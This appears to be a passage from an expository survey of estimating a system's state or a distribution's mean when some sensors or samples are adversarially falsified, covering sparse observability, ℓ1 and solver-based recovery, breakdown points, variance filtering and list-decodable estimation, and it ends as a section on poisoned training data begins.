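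Fawzi and colleagues extend the count to a process that changes over time. The state follows x(t+1) = Fx(t), where F is a known matrix, and p sensors report z(t) = Hx(t) + a(t), where a(t) holds the falsifications. If two possible starting states differ by v, the unfalsified readings they produce at time t differ by HFᵗv. A sensor can distinguish the two states if its entry in HFᵗv is nonzero at any time in the record. Fawzi and colleagues prove that q false sensors are correctable exactly when, for every nonzero v, more than 2q sensors can distinguish the two states. The proof is the same as for single readings, with each sensor's whole record in place of one reading.

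Observing for longer can add a lot of redundancy. Suppose a turntable carries five crates over five scales, moving each crate to the next scale at every step. At any moment, each crate is on only one scale, so no other reading can contradict a false weight. After five steps, every crate has been on every scale, so any difference in the weights appears in all five scales' records. Two false scales can then be corrected, because five is more than twice two. Fawzi and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the components of a state rotate and each has its own sensor.

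Waiting for more readings can increase the number of correctable errors only during the first n steps, where n is the number of unknowns, because later readings are combinations of earlier ones. However long the wait, two different states can produce different readings in at most all p sensors, so the number of correctable false sensors is always less than p/2. If half of the sensors report the history of one state and half report the history of another, no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

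Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026) count equations and unknowns in *Sparsity in control problems*. Over τ time steps, p sensors give pτ equations, but there are n + pτ unknowns, n for the state and one for the possible falsification in each reading. Adding sensors or time steps increases both numbers equally, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations. The problem is solvable only if we assume that few sensors are false.

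Control theorists express the requirement as sparse observability. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2014) calls a system s-sparse observable if it remains observable after any s sensors are removed. Recovering the state when q sensors are false requires 2q-sparse observability. q-sparse observability is not enough, because the analyst does not know which q sensors to remove. If half the sensors are false, the requirement cannot be met, because removing 2q sensors leaves none.

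According to Fawzi and colleagues, any minority of false sensors is correctable for almost all matrices F and H. Real systems are often exceptions because their matrices contain many zeros. The paper's test case, a power network with 14 nodes, has 35 sensors, but only one measures a generator's rotor angle directly. Without that sensor the system is not observable, so some states can be told apart only by its readings, and false readings from that sensor alone can go undetected. Fawzi and colleagues exempt it from attack in their simulations.

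An operator can sometimes make more false sensors correctable by changing how the plant behaves. If a local controller receives trustworthy readings over a wired link and a remote control room receives the same readings over a vulnerable one, a suitable local control law lets the control room correct any minority of false sensors. However, Fawzi and colleagues prove that no control law can bring the plant to rest fast enough despite q false sensors unless q errors are correctable in that system.

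These results assume that the same sensors stay false throughout. Chang, Hu and Tomlin (2015), in *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks*, consider an adversary who can move between sensors. They cite research on traffic networks in which an intruder who gained access at one point could send commands to any intersection. They prove that their method can correct the same maximum number of false sensors at each step as when the false set is fixed. Some systems can still be much more vulnerable when the false set changes. On the turntable, an adversary who falsifies one scale at each step can follow a single crate around and add 5 kilograms to its weight every time, so that all the records of that crate show the same wrong weight.

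### Finding the false sensors

Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any method can correct q errors in a given system, choosing the state that disagrees with the fewest sensors can too. However, doing this directly takes a lot of computation, because it means trying every set of suspect sensors, discarding their readings and testing whether the rest are consistent. With 60 sensors, of which up to 20 may be false, there are about 8 × 10¹⁵ sets to try.

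*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. It also shows that an algorithm can recover the state in polynomial time if at least 2q + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue of F. Each eigenvalue describes how part of the state grows, decays or oscillates. When each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector, as in the turntable example, this condition is equivalent to sparse observability, so the state can be recovered in polynomial time whenever it can be recovered at all. A state that never changes is at the opposite extreme, because all its components share one eigenvalue.

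The usual shortcut is to minimise the total size of the disagreements (the ℓ1 norm) instead of their number (the ℓ0 "norm"). A computer can solve this problem efficiently because it is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Fawzi and colleagues adapted the method from Candès and Tao's work on error correction.

The ℓ1 method requires a stricter condition than counting, which works if every difference in state appears in more than 2q sensors. For the ℓ1 method, the difference must also be spread evenly enough that no q sensors account for half or more of its total size. The five water meters satisfy this for q = 1 if they all have equal weight. But suppose A₁ is believed to be ten times as precise as the others, so the analyst multiplies its disagreements by ten. For the readings 16, 10, 20, 20 and 30, the total disagreement is then 60 for the true flows and only 12 for flows of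 16 and 20. The ℓ1 method therefore chooses 16 and 20, which agrees with the false reading from A₁, while counting still gives the right answer.

Fawzi and colleagues simulated the method with false sensors picked at random. On a random system with 25 unknowns and 20 sensors, it recovered the state in every trial with up to five false sensors, although nine are correctable in principle for almost all systems of that size. On the 14-node network, it always succeeded with up to four false sensors, and more than 90 per cent of the time with up to twelve. An adversary who chose the sensors deliberately could do more damage.

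Shoukry and colleagues keep the exact count but search more efficiently with a satisfiability solver, which looks for true-or-false assignments that meet a list of logical constraints. The solver proposes a set of uncorrupted sensors, and a least-squares calculation tests whether any state fits all their readings. If none does, the algorithm looks for a small group of sensors that cannot all be uncorrupted and adds that fact to the constraints, which eliminates many other proposals at once.

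With readings of 16, 10, 20, 20 and 30, A₁ and A₂ contradict each other, so at least one of them is false. If at most one meter is false, B₁, B₂ and C must be correct. They give flows of 10 and 20, so A₁ is the false meter.

In tests with 60 sensors, learning from such conflicts cut the number of proposals about 50-fold on average, compared with eliminating one proposal at a time. Adding a second rule, which looks for groups that agree, raised the reduction to about 75-fold. The guaranteed maximum number of proposals remains extremely large, so these savings apply only to typical cases. The solver was also faster than the ℓ1 method in every comparison, and the ℓ1 method returned wrong states in several of them. Half of the sensors were false in those comparisons, so neither method was guaranteed to succeed. A commercial optimisation program that searched for the same minimum coped better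 than the solver with additional sensors but worse with additional unknowns. It also had to assume a maximum size for the falsifications, and could give a wrong answer if they were larger.

### What noise changes

A small falsification can go undetected if it falls within the tolerance the analyst must allow for honest error. Redundancy can still guarantee that large falsifications do no more harm than small ones.

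Suppose that each honest water meter can be wrong by up to 1 litre a second, and the analyst accepts any flows that match at least four of the five readings to within 1. At least three of the matched meters are honest, and any three of the five determine both flows. Each estimated flow can therefore be wrong by at most 4, whatever the false meter reads. An adversary can cause an error of 4 only if the honest meters' errors happen to help. For example, if the true flows are 10 and 20, B₁ and B₂ both read 19, and C reads 31, then a false reading of 14 from A₁ makes flows of 14 and 18 acceptable.

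Shoukry and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. If the system is 2q-sparse observable, the error of their estimate is at most a constant times the noise level, regardless of the size of the attack. The constant depends on how well the uncorrupted sensors determine the state, and it can be very large if they barely determine it. For occasional falsifications, *Resilient State Estimation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2019) likewise gives conditions under which the error is insensitive to the size of the false values.

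Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator*, show that keeping the estimation error bounded requires a weaker condition than full recovery does. The system need only be 2q-detectable, which means that after any 2q sensors are removed, anything the remaining sensors cannot measure decays on its own. For example, if a disturbance in a tank drains away within an hour, an operator who cannot measure it will be wrong about it for at most an hour. Without this property, no estimator can keep the error bounded. The estimator they propose computes a separate estimate and runs a residual test for each group of sensors, then merges the results, so it is practical mainly when few sensors are false.

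Noise also affects the faster methods. The Lasso, a version of the ℓ1 method, allows for measurement error, but the analyst must choose how heavily to penalise each suspected falsification. Chang and colleagues pass the output of an ℓ1 method through a Kalman filter, which combines successive estimates with a model of the motion. The filter smooths the noise and removes occasional mistakes by the ℓ1 method. Ballotta and colleagues regard the theory for recorded data as well established, but list real-time estimation, nonlinear systems and a full treatment of noise as unfinished work.

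### Recovering part of the state

The d/2 rule concerns recovery of the whole state, but a system that fails it may still allow some facts to be recovered. Suppose that three meters on the first pipe read 10, two meters on the second read 20 and 26, there is no outlet meter, and at most one reading is false. Here d is 2, so full recovery is impossible. The first flow must still be 10, because at least two of its three meters are correct, but the second could be 20 or 26.

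Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2026) use this pattern of three measurements and two to introduce a general theory of partial recovery in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. The theory identifies the facts about the state that are the same in every explanation of the data with at most q false readings. These facts are the weighted sums of the unknowns that the analyst could compute no matter which 2q measurements were deleted. The set of these sums is called the robust subspace, and it is the intersection of the row spaces of all the matrices left after deleting 2q rows of H.

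Deleting 2q rows is the right test because two explanations with q false readings each can differ in their predictions at up to 2q meters. They agree at the remaining meters, so they also agree on anything those meters determine. The paper proves that nothing else about the state is guaranteed to be recoverable, even with a nonlinear formula. It also shows that any state that disagrees with the fewest readings gives the correct value for every fact that is guaranteed to be recoverable, even if several states tie and are wrong about other things.

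The robust facts may include a combination of unknowns, such as their sum, but none of the unknowns individually. Suppose the plant has one meter on each of its two pipes and three on the outlet, and the readings are 10, 26, 30, 30 and 30. The total is certainly 30, and one pipe meter is false, but the readings don't show which. The buyer knows how much to pay in total but not how to divide the money between the two companies.

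| Meters | d | Lies always detected | Lies always corrected | What survives one lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on each pipe, one on the outlet | 2 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Two on each pipe, one on the outlet | 3 | 2 | 1 | Both flows |
| Three on the first pipe, two on the second | 2 | 1 | 0 | The first flow |
| One on each pipe, three on the outlet | 2 | 1 | 0 | The total |

Halder and colleagues also use the arrangement of two meters on each pipe and one on the outlet, but in their example the two measured quantities are averages, one of three unknowns and the other of two. The five unknowns cannot be recovered even if every reading is correct, though both averages can be recovered when one reading is false. The system would therefore fail a test that considers only full recovery.

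The paper also applies the theory to a small computer network in which an engineer wants to know the delay on each link but can measure only the total delay along certain paths. If one path measurement is false, the engineer can still recover the delays on two links and the sum of the delays on three others, but not those three delays separately. If two are false, the engineer can't determine anything about the delays with certainty.

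Halder and colleagues prove that computing the robust subspace is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. Even deciding whether it covers the whole state is hard, because that is equivalent to deciding whether d is greater than 2q. The problem is easy for some structures, such as when each measurement reads just one of several independent quantities. The analyst then only has to count the measurements of each quantity, because a quantity is robust exactly when it has more than 2q of them.

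Simple repetition, however, uses measurements inefficiently. In one simulation, a signal had 512 components, and each of 3,600 measurements read one component chosen at random. Each component was measured about seven times on average, but only one remained robust against eight false readings, and none against nine.

Measurements that mix all the unknowns tolerate many more false values. For a matrix H whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, Halder and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the whole state is recoverable if q is at most (m − n)/2, and none of it is recoverable if q is larger. With 3,600 measurements of 512 unknowns, this threshold is 1,544. It arises because any n rows of such a matrix determine the state completely. If deleting 2q rows leaves at least n, the remaining rows still determine the whole state. If it leaves fewer, each set of remaining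 rows determines different combinations of the unknowns, and no combination is common to all the sets.

Random mixing achieves the maximum d of m − n + 1, but it lacks the partial protection that repetition gives, so one false reading beyond the threshold removes every guarantee. Within the threshold, the data determine the state if the honest readings are exact, but a computer may still need a very long time to find it.

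### Safety guarantees that fail abruptly

An abrupt loss of this kind matters most when a safety system depends on the estimate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a mobile phone network in which a machine-learning program balances the load between cells. A monitor tracks the estimated load and hands control to a simpler, verified program if the load approaches a limit. The safety proof for this arrangement, called runtime assurance, normally assumes that the monitor receives the true state or an estimate with only random errors. But many of the measurements come from users' phones, which an adversary can own.

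Al-Eryani considers monitors that intervene only after the state has left a normal operating zone. With exact honest measurements, such a monitor keeps the network safe against q false channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable for the quantities that matter to safety. Random errors would weaken this guarantee gradually as they grew, but an adversary who controls one channel more than the system can tolerate can make a safe course of events and an unsafe one produce identical measurements. Better instruments and more computing power do not help distinguish the two.

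The simulated network has six cells and eight measurement channels, and it tolerates one false channel. With two false channels, a monitor that accepted the adversary's preferred explanation never intervened, and the load reached 53 times the limit. A more cautious monitor, which intervened if any state consistent with the data was too close to the limit, kept the load below 60 per cent of the limit. However, an adversary who pushes the load far enough can force this monitor to intervene at any time, so when there is too little redundancy to recover the true state, greater safety means lower availability.

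The number of false channels a system tolerates also depends on what the monitor has to recover, as the theory of partial recovery would predict. In the same network, a monitor could recover the load in a single cell despite two false channels, and the total load despite three. Trusted channels can raise the number much further. Once the network had three counters that the adversary could not influence, those counters determined the state by themselves, so all six phone-based channels could be false. The rule that more than half the sensors must be honest applies only when the analyst has no idea which ones to trust, so a system with trusted sensors can survive a false majority.

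These numbers are sensitive to small modelling errors when engineers estimate the model from data. Sparse observability counts every sensor in which a difference appears, however faintly. A small error in the fitted model can replace a true zero with a tiny number, which makes a difference seem to appear in sensors that cannot detect it. Al-Eryani found that model errors of a fraction of a per cent changed the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three, but changed the strength of the weakest response by only about 1 per cent. He therefore recommends that anyone who publishes such a number also state how strong a response had to be to be counted.

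## Robust estimation when a fraction of the samples is false

The methods so far rely on knowing what each sensor measures. Statisticians more often have thousands of interchangeable samples, such as survey answers, patients' records or training examples, with no conservation law connecting them. The honest samples share only a distribution, and the state to be estimated is a property of that distribution, usually its mean. A consistency check can therefore test only whether the samples as a whole have the shape the analyst expects of honest data.

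### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest corruption fraction ε at which an adversary can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n samples it is 1/n, because a single false value can move the mean anywhere. For the median it is about one half, because the middle value stays within the range of the honest values as long as they are the majority. If the samples are weighted, what matters is the total weight of the false samples, not how many there are. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) notes that a weighted median stays bounded if the false samples hold less than half of the total weight. The trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest, is between the mean and the median in robustness. It breaks down once the false samples exceed that share.

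An estimator that has not broken down can still be wrong. Suppose the honest samples are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and 10 per cent of the sample is false and lies far to the right. The mean can be wrong by any amount. The median is the point x with half of the sample below it, so 0.9Φ(x) = 0.5, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This gives x = 0.14, which is the median's error. A trimmed mean that cuts 10 per cent from each end removes all the false samples, but it also removes the lowest 11 per cent of the honest ones, so its error is 0.21. If the adversary can replace the lowest honest samples instead of only adding false ones, the median's error rises to 0.25.

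The median estimates the mean only when the distribution of the honest samples is symmetric. Waiting times that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 have a median of 0.69, even if every sample is honest. The trimmed mean is less biased in this way when the trimmed share is small.

No estimator can guarantee an error below 0.14 in the symmetric example, however many samples it uses. This follows from an argument that Diakonikolas and Kane give for normal data in general. If two normal distributions have means that are close enough, an adversary can add different false samples to each so that the two mixtures are identical. When ε is 10 per cent, this works for means up to 0.28 apart. An analyst who sees the mixture cannot tell which mean is true, and any single estimate is wrong by at least 0.14 for one of them. The attack is undetectable, like attacks of the form Hc on a power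 grid, but its damage is limited because the adversary controls only a tenth of the sample.

### Why medians fail in high dimensions

Suppose each sample has 10,000 coordinates, and the genuine values in each coordinate are independent and normal with variance 1. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error of 0.14 in every coordinate. The total error, measured as Euclidean distance, is then √(10,000 × 0.14²), or about 14.

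Discarding the samples that lie far from the rest does not solve the problem. An honest sample is about √10,000 = 100 units from the mean, because its 10,000 small deviations add up. An adversary can place each false sample at the same distance by giving it the value 1 in every coordinate. No coordinate looks suspicious, because values near 1 are common among the honest samples. These false samples move the median of each coordinate by 0.14, but move the mean of each coordinate by only 0.1. The mean's total error is 10, while the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples, is wrong by about 11. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the worst-case errors of these estimators grow at least as fast as ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

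A much smaller error is possible in principle. The Tukey median, which John Tukey proposed in 1975, is based on looking at the samples along every direction, not only along the coordinate axes. In any one direction, the honest samples follow a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the median of all the samples is within 0.14 of the true mean, sampling noise aside. A point that is within 0.14 of the median in every direction is therefore at most 0.28 from the true mean, whatever the number of coordinates. But the number of directions to check grows exponentially with d, and computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general.

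For decades, statisticians had to choose between estimators that were robust in high dimensions and ones they could compute. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. The work was first released in 2016, the same year that Lai, Rao and Vempala independently published an efficient method whose error grows very slowly with the dimension.

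### Filtering by excess variance

The faster of the two algorithms in the 2019 paper is a filter, which relies on the fact that false samples that shift the mean also increase the variance. Suppose that honest data have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that a fraction ε = 0.1 of the samples lie 10 units away from the others in that direction. These samples shift the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1 and add ε(1 − ε) × 10² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 to the variance. In general, to shift the mean by s, a fraction ε of the samples must lie about s/ε away on average, which adds about s²/ε to the variance. An adversary cannot hide this added variance, even by making each false sample look ordinary on its own.

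In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the variance of each coordinate is 0.99, slightly less than for honest data. Along the diagonal, the direction in which all the coordinates increase together, the variance is about 900. The filter finds such directions and works as follows:

1. Discard any samples much farther from the centre than honest samples could be.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining samples. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the greatest variance in any direction, and the matching eigenvector gives the direction.
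3. If this variance is close to the value expected for honest data, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each sample lies from the mean in that direction. Find a distance beyond which there are many more samples than honest data would produce, remove those samples, and return to step 2.

In the example, the honest samples' positions along the diagonal scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the false samples are all at 100, and the mean is at 10. Removing everything more than 20 units from the mean removes all the false samples in one round. Subtler falsifications take more rounds, and each round may remove some honest samples too. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for normal data and a small ε, the filter can set the cutoff so that more than two thirds of the removed samples are false, so each round lowers the fraction of false samples. When the honest data may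 have heavier tails, a fixed cutoff can fail, so another version removes extreme samples at random, with a probability that increases with the square of their distance from the mean.

The filter does not have to find every false sample, because those it misses cannot have moved the mean far. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that if the variance in every direction is at most 1 + λ, the error of the mean is at most a constant times δ + √(ελ), where δ measures how far deleting a share ε of the honest samples could move their mean. The residual test on a power grid gives no such guarantee against an adversary who controls the right meters.

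Filtering is also a consistency check, but it compares the data with an assumed shape, whereas the residual test compares them with a physical law. Excess variance is evidence of falsification only if the analyst knows how much variance honest data have. If the honest samples had a variance of 900 along the diagonal, the filter would delete many of them.

### Error rates and what they assume

False samples can distort an estimate more when the analyst can assume less about the honest data. Suppose 1 per cent of the samples lie 10 units from the rest, which shifts the mean by 0.1 and adds about 1 to the variance. An analyst who knows that the honest data are normal with a variance of 1 can easily tell that these samples are false. But if the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 2, the samples could be genuine rare events, and deleting them could shift the mean by 0.1 in the opposite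 direction.

The table gives the error rates that Diakonikolas and Kane report for efficient algorithms under different assumptions. The rates in the last column are up to constant factors, for honest samples whose variance is 1 or at most 1.

| Assumption about the honest data | Error grows as | Error at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with known covariance, and the adversary can only add samples | ε | 0.01 |
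| Known covariance, and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Known covariance and a bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Only an upper limit on the variance in every direction | √ε | 0.1 |

These errors remain even with unlimited data, and reaching them takes about d/ε² samples for the second row and d/ε for the last. Each rate is the best possible under its assumption, apart from constant factors. For normal data, an adversary who can delete honest samples as well as add false ones raises the error of efficient algorithms from the first row to the second. Algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, which are a broad class, would need more than polynomial time to do better against such an adversary.

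Theoretical guarantees of this kind had not always led to practical methods. In 1997 Peter Huber, one of the founders of robust statistics, complained that the robust methods of the time could not handle a table of about 2,000 rows by 50 columns. In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) found that a direct implementation of their filter often removed no false samples because its thresholds were set too cautiously. They then adjusted the threshold until the filter removed roughly a fraction ε of the data.

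They tested this version on normal data with 100 to 400 coordinates, 100,000 to 400,000 samples and 10 per cent of the samples false. Its error nearly matched that of the mean of the honest samples alone, while the errors of the plain mean, the geometric median and simple distance-based pruning all grew with the dimension. The pattern held for every kind of false data they tried, but they did not test an adversary who designed the false samples to defeat the tuned filter.

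### As the false share approaches one half

Most of these guarantees require ε to be small. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (Chen, Sridharan and Steurer, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that works for every ε below one half. If the honest data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the algorithm's error is proportional to σ√(ε/(1 − 2ε)), which is the best possible rate. Two earlier filters also tolerate any ε below one half, but their errors grow faster as ε approaches that limit. When ε is 49 per cent, the new algorithm's error is about 5σ, ignoring constants, while the earlier filters' errors are 35σ and almost 250σ.

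Two rival explanations of the data must both accept at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the samples as honest. The proof by Chen, Sridharan and Steurer uses this overlap to limit how much the two explanations' values for the mean can differ. The overlap plays the same role as the rule about 2q sensors in state recovery.

Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point under Constraints*, show that the overlap also determines how much information the sample contains. If k of N normal samples are false, estimating the mean is at least as hard, up to a constant factor, as estimating it from N − 2k honest samples. An analyst with 1,000 samples of which 490 are false might thus expect to have 510 useful ones, but effectively has 20. The best possible squared error for normal data with variance σ² is, up to constants, the larger of

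σ²d / (N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The first term is ordinary sampling error at the reduced sample size, so it shrinks as more data are collected. The second is the error caused by the false samples, which remains regardless of sample size. It grows only logarithmically as ε approaches one half, so for normal data the error stays moderate until ε is very close to one half. At ε = 49 per cent, the second term corresponds to an error of about 1.1σ.

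Smaller errors are possible if the adversary cannot control the noise in the false samples. Suppose someone secretly moves some of the sensors, so that they measure the wrong quantity with the usual random error. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) studies such a case and shows that the error can then be made arbitrarily small, even when nearly half of the samples are false. Because the noise blurs every sample in the same known way, an analyst with enough data can undo the blurring and look for the value that more than half of the samples share. However, the number of samples required grows exponentially with 1/r², where r is the desired error.

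### Samples of unequal reliability

A single ε treats all the samples as equally suspect, but an analyst often trusts some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, let each sample i have its own known probability λᵢ of being false. For data that lie within a fixed range, the best possible squared error is proportional to the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

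1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of samples with a λᵢ of at most t. Raising the threshold admits more samples, which reduces the first term, but it also admits more falsehood.

Suppose that an analyst has 100 samples that each have a 1 per cent chance of being false and 10,000 that each have a 20 per cent chance. Using only the first group gives an error of 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 0.01. Using all 10,100 gives 0.0001 + 0.04, or about 0.04, so the analyst does better by discarding 99 per cent of the data. If the reliable group had only 10 samples, using it alone would give an error of about 0.1, and it would be better to keep everything.

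The method needs only upper estimates of the λᵢ that are within a constant factor of the true values. The same threshold rule gives the best rate for one-dimensional normal data. For d-dimensional normal data, the squared error Chaudhuri and colleagues achieve and the limit they prove differ by a factor of √d. They suggest that giving the unreliable samples small weights might do better than discarding them.

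### When most of the data are false

If half or more of the samples are false, no method can guarantee the right answer. Suppose that 40 per cent of a meter's readings scatter around 10, another 40 per cent scatter around 16, and the rest lie elsewhere. The true flow could be 10, with the readings around 16 false, or it could be 16, with the readings around 10 false. The data are the same in both cases, so any single answer is wrong by at least 3 in one of them. The sample alone can't show which case is true. Assuming that most samples are genuine, with ε below one half, prevents such a tie.

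The sample can still rule out most answers. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) gives efficient algorithms for list-decodable learning, a term Balcan and others introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. If a share α of the samples is genuine, a list of about 1/α candidates is enough. False samples that resemble the genuine ones can bias the answer only a little, and false samples that look very different form separate clusters. A cluster must contain a share α of the data to be mistaken for the genuine one, so there can be only about 1/α such clusters. In the meter example, α is 0.4 and the list is 10 and 16.

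Charikar and colleagues prove that one candidate for the mean is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, where α is the fraction of samples that are honest and σ is the largest standard deviation of the honest data in any direction. If only a tenth of the samples are honest, this is about 5σ, ignoring the constant. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates.

The analyst can then choose from the list using a few verified samples, which are known to come from the honest distribution. Charikar and colleagues call this combination of a large untrusted sample and a small verified one the semi-verified model. In the meter example, a single verified reading of 10.8 would be enough to identify the right candidate if honest readings have a standard deviation of 1. With m candidates, about log(m) verified samples are usually enough.

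Unlike a power grid's protected meters, which must be able to determine the grid's state by themselves, verified samples can be useful even when there are far too few to produce an estimate alone. An analyst would need about 10,000 verified samples to estimate a mean with 10,000 coordinates to within one standard deviation from those samples alone. But if the untrusted data have already narrowed the answer to ten well-separated candidates, a handful of verified samples is enough to choose between them. The verified samples must represent the honest distribution, so an adversary who can influence which samples the analyst verifies can still determine the answer.

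The two models are closely related. If k verified samples would be enough to find the answer, an analyst with no verified samples can draw many groups of k samples from the untrusted data and compute an answer from each. About one group in (1/α)^k contains only honest samples, so a list of roughly (1/α)^k answers will probably include a good one.

Choosing well from a list does not help if even the best candidate is inaccurate. For normal data with a variance of 1, any list whose length is only polynomial in 1/α can have a best error of about √log(1/α). Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could contain a more accurate candidate. They proved that an error of r requires, and can be achieved with, a list of length

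L = exp(C log²(1/α)/r²),

where C stands for a constant that differs between the two bounds. The length does not depend on the number of coordinates, which nobody had known before. It can be enormous, however. If a quarter of the samples are honest and C is 1, an error of 0.5 takes about 2,000 candidates and an error of 0.1 takes about 10⁸³.

An analyst with such a list needs about log(L)/r² verified samples to pick a candidate with an error of about r. Estimating the mean from verified samples alone takes about d/r². The untrusted data therefore reduce the number of verified samples needed only if d is larger than log(L), which is about 190 for the longer list. Chen, Compton and colleagues also give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when α and r are fixed, but the exponent of d in its running time grows with log(L), so very accurate lists are still a theoretical result.

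### Unknown corruption and unknown distributions

The main objection to these methods is that they require information an analyst seldom has. Many require the value of ε, and all require some knowledge of the honest distribution. Luo and Gao (2024) point out in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that an analyst cannot determine ε from the sample, because the false samples can follow any distribution, including the honest one. A sample with no visible anomalies could be free of false data, or 5 per cent of it could be false and well disguised.

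Not knowing ε, the fraction of false samples, matters little for the estimate itself. The median does not use ε. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, describe a way to convert any robust estimator that needs a close upper bound on ε into one that needs none and is almost as accurate.

Lepski's method, a general technique that Luo and Gao mention, shows how this is possible. The analyst runs the estimator with a series of guesses for ε, each of which gives an estimate with a margin of error around it. If a guess is high enough, the region within that margin contains the true value, so the regions from all such guesses overlap. The analyst picks the smallest guess whose region overlaps the regions of all the larger guesses.

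Experiments also suggest that a wrong guess about the corrupted fraction often does little harm. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) fixed the true corruption at 20 per cent and ran several estimators with assumed values from 1 to 46 per cent. Most performed almost identically across that range. One, a gradient-descent method, became less accurate when the assumed value was too low.

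It is much harder to state how accurate the estimate is. If the fraction of false samples, ε, is known, Luo and Gao show that the median of n normal samples with variance 1 is within about 2.6 × (1.36/√n + ε) of the true mean with 95 per cent probability, provided that n is large and ε small. For 10,000 samples and an ε of 1 per cent, the margin is 0.06. An analyst who knows only that ε is at most 5 per cent could use 5 per cent in the formula, but the margin would stay large even if none of the samples were false.

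Luo and Gao found the best interval that adjusts itself to the unknown ε. Its length is proportional to

1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

Even if no sample is false, the confidence interval's length shrinks only as 1/√log n. Halving it means raising the sample size to its fourth power, for example from 10,000 to 10¹⁶, whereas halving an ordinary confidence interval takes only four times as many samples. The interval shrinks this slowly because genuine data centred on 0 look almost the same as data centred slightly higher with a few false samples on the left. The two cases differ clearly only far out in the right-hand tail, where very few samples fall.

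Later work found the same problem in other settings. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) extended the result to many coordinates, where n/d replaces n in the first term. They also gave evidence that efficient algorithms cannot construct the best region, although they can estimate the mean without knowing ε. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) considered a weaker adversary who can shift the false samples but not change their noise. Not knowing ε still leads to wider intervals. If the variance of the noise is also unknown, no valid interval can shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so making it ten times shorter takes at least a hundred million times as many samples.

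Analysts who cannot justify any value of ε can instead ask how much falsification would change their conclusion. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, regard the ordinary breakdown point as too pessimistic because it considers only unbounded errors. Their version is the smallest share of the samples that someone would have to change to move the estimate by a chosen amount. For a thousand normal readings with a standard deviation of 1, moving the mean by 0.5 takes one change, while moving the median that far takes about 190, or 19 per cent of the readings.

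Ke and Avella Medina also compute the reverse, the largest shift that changing m samples can cause. This works even if the data are already falsified. If m samples are false, the honest sample differs from the received one in m places, so its median must lie within that shift of the received median. They use the same idea to find how many altered observations would reverse the result of a statistical test. The analyst still has to judge whether someone could have falsified that many samples.

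It is harder to avoid the problem of not knowing the honest distribution. An analyst can assume only a limit on the variance and accept the larger √ε error, but still needs some basis for choosing that limit. If the honest data include a small group that differs from the rest, a robust method may treat its members as false because it can't distinguish them from a small group of false records. Diakonikolas and colleagues encountered this when they tried a version of the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that plotting these people along the two main directions of genetic variation roughly reproduces the map of Europe. Adding false records destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. But the filter also removed genuine records, particularly from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the data. The researchers thought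 it reasonable for a robust method to count these four as outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

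## Poisoned training data

The methods described so far judge data against a standard that the adversary cannot change. Grid operators know the measurement model H from the layout of their lines, and statisticians assume they know roughly how much uncorrupted samples vary. A machine-learning model has to learn the relation between data and state from examples, so an adversary who adds false examples can change the standard, as the second company did when it doctored the water plant's old logs.

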